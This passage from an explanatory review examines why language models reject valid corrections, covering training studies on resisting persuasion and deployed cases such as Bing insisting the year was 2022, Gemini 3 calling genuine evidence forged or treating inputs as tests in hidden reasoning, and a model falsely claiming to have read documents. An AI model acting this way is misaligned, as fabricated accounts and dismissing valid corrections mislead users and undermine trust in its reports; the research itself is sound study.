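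These differences mean that remedies developed for people may not work on models. One remedy is to warn people about a bias, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CogBias* that such warnings backfired on a group of judgement tests that included sunk costs and anchoring. Organisations also try to prevent escalation by having someone new review a failing project. The survey's small positive score for GPT-4o suggests that this might help slightly. For o4-mini it would have made escalation slightly worse, because the model gave the failing division half a million dollars more when a predecessor had chosen it.

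## Whether training models to resist pressure makes them refuse valid corrections

The last of the four explanations of over-stubbornness is that models learn it when developers train them to resist objections. To test this, researchers compare how often the same model abandons right answers, and how often it corrects wrong ones, before and after that training.

### Training in one direction or in both

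The question dates from *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), in which Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained separate copies of three models to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do whichever was appropriate.

The training data came from two small models that debated trivia questions under instructions to persuade, accept or resist. At each turn, the software collected alternative replies and scored each one by counting the right answers in it and in the conversation that followed. Pairs of replies with different answers became training examples. The main training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

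In half of the test conversations, the earlier answer was right and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the rest, the earlier answer was wrong and the other speaker offered the right one. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer.

| Model | Answer so far | No extra training | Accept-only | Resist-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Right | 25% | 21% | 65% | 53% |
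| Mistral 7B | Wrong | 66% | 63% | 22% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | 27% | 28% | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong | 59% | 57% | 19% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Right | 55% | 42% | 51% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Wrong | 62% | 66% | 14% | 69% |

Training models only to resist pressure at least doubled how often the two smaller models kept right answers, but cut how often they accepted corrections by about two thirds. The 70B model's result is less clearly a sign of stubbornness, because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all. That probably also explains why it kept no more right answers than before.

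Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that training models only on examples of acceptance generally improved acceptance, but in their table only the 70B model improved. Training on examples of both acceptance and resistance raised overall accuracy by 11 to 18 points, mostly by improving resistance.

One test question asked who, apart from Geoff Hurst, scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The resist-only model answered incorrectly. When the other speaker correctly named Martin Peters, the model stood by its answer and falsely claimed that Peters's goal was an own goal by Helmut Haller, a West German player.

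A test of resistance alone would miss this problem, because the resist-only model does about as well on it as the model trained on both. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the resist-only model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points and that of the model trained on both rose by 0.2, while the original 70B model's fell by 33.

### How the amount of training matters

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,300 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and 946 about safety. Over three turns, a simulated user argued for a wrong option if the model's first answer was right, and for the right option if it was wrong. Every message named that option as the answer, and six of the seven versions added an appeal, such as one to evidence, authority or fear. After each turn, the model answered the question again, but this check was not kept in the conversation.

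Of the nine models tested, GPT-4o was the hardest to mislead on knowledge questions, but it still abandoned 51% of its right answers, and it corrected 85% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave way almost regardless of who was right, abandoning 97% of its right answers and correcting 99% of its wrong ones. The paper treats GPT-4o's lower rate of correction as a form of stubbornness. But GPT-4o was also much better at telling valid corrections from false arguments, and its resistance to false arguments matters far more than the few corrections it missed.

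Tan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on half of the questions and tested it on the rest. One set of training examples rewarded only resisting misleading arguments. The other, which they call Holistic, also rewarded accepting valid ones.

| Training | Knowledge: wrong answers put right | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers put right | Safety: right answers abandoned |
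|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the data | 92% | 72% | 65% | 14% |
| Resist-only, all the data | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic, all the data | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

After training on all the resist-only data, the model rejected nearly every argument, true or false. On knowledge questions, its *d*′, which measures how well a model tells valid criticism from invalid, was 0.41 before training and 0.44 afterwards. The training made the model far less willing to change an answer but hardly any better at judging which answers to change.

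*AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) reports that after holistic training, a model's accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4% to 77%, and that the model still accepted 70% of valid corrections. This account, by A*STAR, the Singaporean research agency where some of the researchers work, is flattering because both results come from the safety questions. On the knowledge questions, the same model still abandoned about three quarters of its right answers.

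A version trained on a fifth of the resist-only data did about as well as the Holistic version. On knowledge questions, it accepted slightly more corrections and abandoned slightly fewer right answers. On safety questions, it accepted 6 points fewer corrections and abandoned about the same share of right answers. Much of the harm from resist-only training therefore seems to come from using too much of it. But the differences between these two versions are small, and the results come from a single model.

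Training raised the share of right first answers on the safety questions from 72% to about 90%, which left only about 50 wrong answers to correct, compared with 132 before. The rates measured after training therefore describe a smaller and probably harder set of questions. On the knowledge questions, first-answer accuracy hardly changed, so the rates before and after training are easier to compare.

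### When the correction is a piece of evidence

In that experiment, true and false arguments took the same form, so a model could tell them apart only by judging their content. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, made the two easier to tell apart. When the model's answer was right, a user proposed a wrong one without giving a reason. When its answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with supporting evidence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article.

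Researchers trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on examples of resisting pressure, examples of using evidence, or both. The table shows how the rates changed for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Resist-only: right answers abandoned | Resist-only: wrong answers put right | Both: right answers abandoned | Both: wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −27 | 0 | −21 | +12 |
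| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −42 | +10 | −47 | +14 |
| True-or-false claims | −33 | −54 | −26 | +1 |
| Mathematics problems | −26 | −18 | +11 | +7 |

The side effect depends heavily on the task. After being trained only to resist pressure, the model got better at both resisting pressure and using evidence on lesser-known facts, but it lost most of its ability to use evidence on true-or-false claims. Before training, it corrected about 80% of its wrong answers to such claims, as measured on a separate part of the data, and that rate probably fell below 30%. It also abandoned about 91% of its right answers before training, and that rate probably fell to just under 60%.

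On the mathematics problems, resist-only training lowered the correction rate by 18 points when a worked solution came as a reference note, and by 53 points when the user presented the same solution as their own view. The model had apparently learned to resist corrections from users in particular. On the true-or-false claims, the two drops were almost equal.

Across all four models, resist-only training reduced capitulation in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse, sometimes only very slightly, at using evidence when it came as a neutral note, from the user, or both. Losses of 18 points or more with neutral notes occurred only in the two Llama models, on true-or-false claims and mathematics. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3 8B, which rarely capitulated before the training and did so more often afterward.

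Training on both kinds of example improved every measure in 9 of the 16 combinations. In one of the other seven, the decline was half a point. The clearest benefit was on Llama's true-or-false claims, where adding examples of valid evidence removed the 54-point loss and kept most of the gain in resistance.

### Tentative corrections from a user

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to a user who is right but unsure. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user suggest the right answer, adding "I am not sure".

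After fine-tuning on examples of disagreeing with false claims, Llama 2 7B accepted 35% of these suggestions, Mistral 7B 27% and Qwen2.5 7B 47%. The same fine-tuning raised their accuracy on questions that contained a false claim from 7–12% to 20–24%. The paper gives no acceptance rates for the original models without a special prompt. When prompted to reason step by step, the original models accepted 75%, 61% and 73%, respectively, but the prompt may have made them more receptive, so fine-tuning could have lowered acceptance by less than the difference between the two sets of figures.

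Beigi and colleagues also tested their own method, SMART. It searches through many chains of reasoning, rewards each step that reduces the model's uncertainty about the right answer, and then trains the model on these chains with reinforcement learning. Acceptance was 72%, 65% and 80%, and accuracy on questions with a false claim was 43 to 50%, both higher than for the fine-tuned models.

This happened even though the training cases, as the paper defines them, contained only unfounded challenges and false claims. Rewarding the reasoning may have taught the models to check a claim before rejecting it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did less well, with acceptance rates of 36 to 50%.

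### Whether one failure must grow as the other shrinks

When an intervention changes only how readily a model changes its answer, it trades giving in to pressure against refusing valid corrections. Lee came close to this case by steering the hidden states of Qwen3 4B towards those it had when it kept right answers. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy also made models accept less from a reliable source. In frontier models, the drop in sycophancy was closely correlated with the drop in acceptance (0.87).

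In the steering test, however, Qwen3 4B had to answer at once. Lee also tested the model without steering, comparing replies of up to 96 tokens with replies of up to 1,024. On science questions, the longer limit raised the correction rate from 21% to 50%, while the model abandoned 3.6% of its right answers under both limits. Room to reason can therefore make a model better at accepting corrections without making it more likely to give up right answers under pressure.

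Lee found similar evidence in the hidden states, with a probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. The probe also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but with long replies it didn't improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence alone.

Ma and colleagues argue that the trade-off has a basis inside the network. They compared the 50 neurons most involved in giving way to pressure with the 50 most involved in using evidence, and found that 19 to 45 were in both groups, depending on the model and questions. The steering directions for the two behaviours were also similar. But the researchers looked for both behaviours by comparing the network's state after a second message with its state when there was none, so any reaction common to all second messages would appear in both results. A control with an irrelevant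 message would show how much of the overlap is specific to changing an answer.

To give in less to wrong pushback and also accept more valid corrections, a model needs some ability to detect when its answer is wrong. Lee steered Qwen3 4B to keep its answer only when a classifier predicted that the answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the answer key replaced the classifier.

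Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' results suggest that a trained model gets this information from the probabilities it assigns to answers. After training on both kinds of example, whether Llama 3.1 8B switched depended mainly on the probabilities of its old answer and the proposed one. Those two probabilities alone predicted 96% of its decisions, and knowing whether the proposed answer was correct did not significantly improve the prediction. Such a model will still keep a wrong answer that it rates as more probable than the correct one, which may be why Holistic training helped so little on difficult knowledge questions.

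Some researchers now include valid user opinions in the training data from the start. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) pairs prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, so that the model does not learn to always disagree. After training on 1,000 such pairs, Mistral 7B's sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2%. That figure does not measure whether the model still accepted valid corrections.

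### What the training studies imply for the fourth explanation

These experiments confirm that training a model to hold firm can cause over-stubbornness, since the same model refused far more valid corrections after the training than before. Tan and colleagues' resist-only model refused 86% of valid corrections on knowledge questions, so it almost certainly held to some answers in which it had little confidence, as this explanation predicts. The studies did not test the other prediction, that such training affects a model only when someone disagrees. An experimenter could test it by measuring whether the trained models also become more confident when they merely see their earlier answers again.

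It is much less clear how far such training explains stubbornness in the models people use. The resist-only data was deliberately one-sided, and the studies trained only open models. None compared a commercial model before and after its developer's own training against sycophancy.

Tan and colleagues compared successive versions of three open model families, all from 2024 or earlier. On safety questions, the newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models each abandoned more right answers than the older versions. The newer Mistral and Qwen models also accepted more corrections, so the developers' training seems to have made those models easier to persuade toward both right and wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer corrections than Llama 3 8B (72% compared with 91%), but it also abandoned more right answers, which training to hold firm would not explain.

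## Reports from deployed systems

Users of commercial chatbots sometimes publish conversations in which a model rejected a plainly valid correction. In two well-known cases, the user and the model disagreed about what year it was.

### Bing and the year 2022

In February 2023, a Reddit user testing Microsoft's new Bing chatbot asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had been in cinemas for about two months, but Bing replied that it would not come out until 16 December 2022. Bing also correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) quotes Bing trying to reconcile the two dates by saying that 12 February 2023 comes before 16 December 2022.

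*Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces much of the argument that followed. The user pointed out that 2022 can't be in the future if it is already 2023. Bing accepted the logic, but resolved the contradiction by withdrawing its correct statement about the year. It said that today was 12 February 2022, apologised for having said 2023, and told the user to wait about ten months for the film.

This comes close to hallucination snowballing as Zhang and colleagues define it. Bing gave the right year when the user asked only for the date, and denied it only after the year conflicted with its claim about the film.

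Bing could not see a calendar on the user's side, so the user could only assert the date and report that their phone showed 2023. Nothing the user wrote changed Bing's answer. It suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus, claimed to have reliable sources for the date, and finally told the user to apologise, change the subject or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

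By the end, Bing may have been continuing a quarrel more than defending its claim about the date. At one point the user, apparently by mistake, offered to give reasons to believe that it was 2022, which was Bing's own position, and Bing rejected the offer.

The evidence for all this is a set of screenshots. Willison concluded that they were probably genuine rather than a prank, because they resembled other people's conversations with Bing and the user had an ordinary comment history. When Pringle's magazine, *Fortune*, showed Microsoft the replies, a spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during the preview.

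### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, attributes unhelpful replies of this kind to long conversations. After 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. In a second post with the same main title, Microsoft announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day. After the fifth exchange, the user had to start a new topic, and the earlier text was cleared.

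The length of the conversation explains the later stages of the argument better than its beginning. Willison quotes or describes 12 messages from the user, and Bing changed the year in its reply to the fourth. Willison may have left some messages out, but the error probably came well before the fifteenth question. Bing sometimes copied the user's wording, as when it repeated the phrase "trust me on this one". But the user's messages were mild, so copying does not readily explain Bing's hostility.

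The limit would have ended the argument sooner, and clearing the text would have removed the false claim about the film from the model's input. Laban and Hayashi's advice to start again would also remove it. Starting again might not have prevented the first mistake. According to instructions that several testers extracted from Bing, the model's own knowledge ended in 2021, before the film came out. Under the same instructions, it was to search the web whenever results might help.

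Willison also guessed from these instructions that Microsoft had relied on a written description of how Bing should behave, without the training on human feedback that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. If he was right, training to hold firm probably didn't cause Bing's stubbornness in this case.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. According to his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed the model news articles, images, Wikipedia entries and Google Image Search results, which were far better evidence than the Bing user had. The model replied that he had made them with generative AI to trick it, and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as proof.

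Karpathy then noticed that he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right. *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (The Hans India, 2025) reports that the model apologised and explained that its training data ended in 2024.

Karpathy thought he might have been given an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, or none, the model had less reason to believe him than the public version would have.

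### Why the date is a special case

The claim that the current year is 2024 was once true, unlike the claim that the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899. A model trained on text that ends in 2024 has learned a claim that was true when people wrote the text and later became false, with no change in the model. Developers also release models months after their training data ends, and people keep using them for longer still. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* illustrates this gap with an informal test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

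The model's suspicion of the user also has some basis. People do invent scenarios and forge screenshots, and a model without search can't check an article against its source. How far the evidence should move it depends on how likely forgery is and on what it believed at the start. Let *p* be the probability that the user's date is right, and *q* the chance that a user would present such material if the date were wrong. If every user with the right date could present it, the model's new confidence in that date should be

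*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*].

Suppose the model thinks that one user in ten would forge the material. If it starts 95% sure that the year is 2024, its confidence in 2025 should rise only from 5% to 34%, and it should keep its answer. If it starts at 50%, its confidence in 2025 should rise to 91%. The model is equally suspicious in both cases, so it goes wrong in the first because it started too sure of 2024. It could have inferred from how developers release models that its knowledge was probably out of date.

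More documents from the same user may add little evidence, because someone who forged one could have forged them all. Users do not normally control search results, so it was reasonable for Gemini to give them more weight. But that does not justify Gemini's reporting signs of forgery in genuine images, which added new false claims in support of an earlier one.

How a model responds to correction about the date therefore does not reliably predict how it will respond on other subjects. It does show that a model can treat good evidence for a correction as further proof of deception. When that happens, giving the model more evidence may not change its answer.

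### Doubts that search did not remove

Search did not always correct Gemini 3's mistaken belief about the date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking the model to edit a factual newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The summary of the model's reasoning that Google shows to users described the newsletter as fiction set in the future. The model's reply offered ordinary editing suggestions and gave no hint of this.

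*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) found the same thing three months later, with search in use. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning described the news reports it found as "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the US vice president hosting a radio show, it described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that someone was testing it. The author writes that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a long stretch of text treating the situation as hypothetical.

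In these examples, the doubts appeared before the model had given any answer to defend. That favours the explanation that the model learned the old date too firmly in training over the two that depend on its own earlier text. The examples also reverse the pattern of an apology followed by the same error, because the model accepted the new date in its reply but not in its reasoning. A test that scored only the replies would have missed the problem.

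Two other causes are possible, but neither has been tested. Blair speculates that Google trained the model heavily on evaluations, which taught it to expect any unusual input to be a test. A commenter on the later post wonders whether the behavior was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take control of a model with hidden text that gives it false information about its situation. If so, the training would have made the model harder both to deceive and to correct, as resist-only training did in the experiments by Tan and colleagues.

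Another commenter describes a problem unrelated to dates. This user gave Gemini a document, asked it to find errors, fixed them and pasted in the new version. Gemini insisted that the errors were still there. This looks like over-stubbornness, because the model had the corrected text, but the old version was also in the conversation and the model may have confused the two.

### Corrections in the middle of an answer

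Models sometimes catch such mistakes unprompted. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (January 2026) compared how several systems answered when asked whether 2027 was next year.

| System | First verdict | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | No | Said that next year was 2028 and the year after that 2027 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2, free version) | No | Apologised and said that 2027 was next year |
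| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Stated the date, reconsidered, and said that 2027 was next year |
| Gemini 3 | Correct | No correction needed |

The three wrong answers began the same way. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, then put the years in an impossible order to fit its first word, while ChatGPT and Claude retracted theirs. A wrong first word therefore does not commit a model to defending it, even when the question makes that mistake easy. When Claude corrected itself, it told the user "you're right to question this", although the user had only asked a question.

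A model can also apologise for an error and then repeat it. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user noticed that the model had described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" in its reasoning, and asked it what day it was. The model apologised for "a complete error" and then said that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

### The False-Correction Loop

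*Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint by the independent researcher Konishi, describes a similar pattern in one long dialogue with a commercial model referred to as Model Z. The model claimed to have read scientific documents that it had not read, and invented page numbers, section headings and document identifiers for them. In what Konishi calls the False-Correction Loop, the model apologised, claimed that it had now read the document, and immediately invented new details.

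The model held to its claim that it had read the document, not to any particular detail, since the details changed each time. If it could not open the document, more effort would not have produced the right details, and the only honest correction was to say so. This distinguishes the loop from a dispute about a fact the model knows.

Konishi attributes the loop to a "reward hierarchy" that favours coherence and engagement over accuracy, but the study looked only at the model's output, which can't show how the developer rewarded the model in training. Konishi also calls the behaviour reproducible, but the model may have repeated it within one conversation simply because it was following its own earlier replies. Other researchers can't easily check, because the preprint does not name the model. The general pattern of apologising and repeating an error predates November 2025, since the Gemini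 2.5 user had run into it that spring.

### Developers' statements and related figures

When Google released Gemini 3, Anca Dragan, who helps lead its training after the initial stage, praised the model for telling her what she needed to hear "instead of just cheering me on". *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes her but argues nearly the opposite, that the model flatters users and reverses itself too readily. Both could be right, and so could Karpathy, because a model may hold to a belief about the date and still give way on a matter of opinion.

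The same article cites a test of how readily models admit ignorance, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company asked factual questions and measured how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 51% for GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

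Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and about 41% incorrectly, and declined only about 6%. Users of such a model have many confident errors to correct. However, the test stops at the first answer, so it does not measure whether the model would admit an error once someone pointed it out.

Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's AI-powered answers in their first week were a thumbs up. This is even less direct evidence about stubbornness, because the figure covers helpful replies of every kind and does not separate out disputes.

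OpenAI also responded to a viral video in September 2026. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. Outdated training data cannot explain the error, because the word's spelling has not changed. An OpenAI employee said that the voice mode was running an older model rather than GPT-6, so a report about a product may reveal little about its developer's newest model.

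### Why reports cannot give a rate

Suppose a chatbot receives a million valid corrections a day. It would wrongly reject 100 of them at a rate of one in 10,000, and 100,000 at a rate of one in ten. Even 100 is more than enough to supply the screenshots that reach the news, so news coverage might look much the same at either rate.

Published reports are also an unrepresentative sample. People share amusing failures, and Karpathy called the argument about the year his "most amusing" interaction with Gemini 3. Errors about the year or the spelling of a word are also easy for anyone to recognise. A user who believes a model's defence of a false claim about an obscure subject doesn't know there is an error to report, so the most harmful errors may be reported least often.

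Reports are more informative when others can replicate the results. Blair says that most of her experiments on Gemini 3 are easy to replicate, and in the later post, the first question the author tried produced a confused chain of reasoning. This suggests that doubts about the date were common in that model, although neither author counted how often they occurred.

To estimate how often models reject valid corrections, researchers need a sample of conversations that nobody chose for being strange. Huang and colleagues' check of GPT-5.2 replies and the user-feedback study on naturalistic data came closer to using such a sample, but neither measured that rate separately. A developer could do so by sampling conversations from its own logs in which a user disputes an answer, checking who was right, and counting how often the model kept a wrong answer and how often it abandoned a right one.
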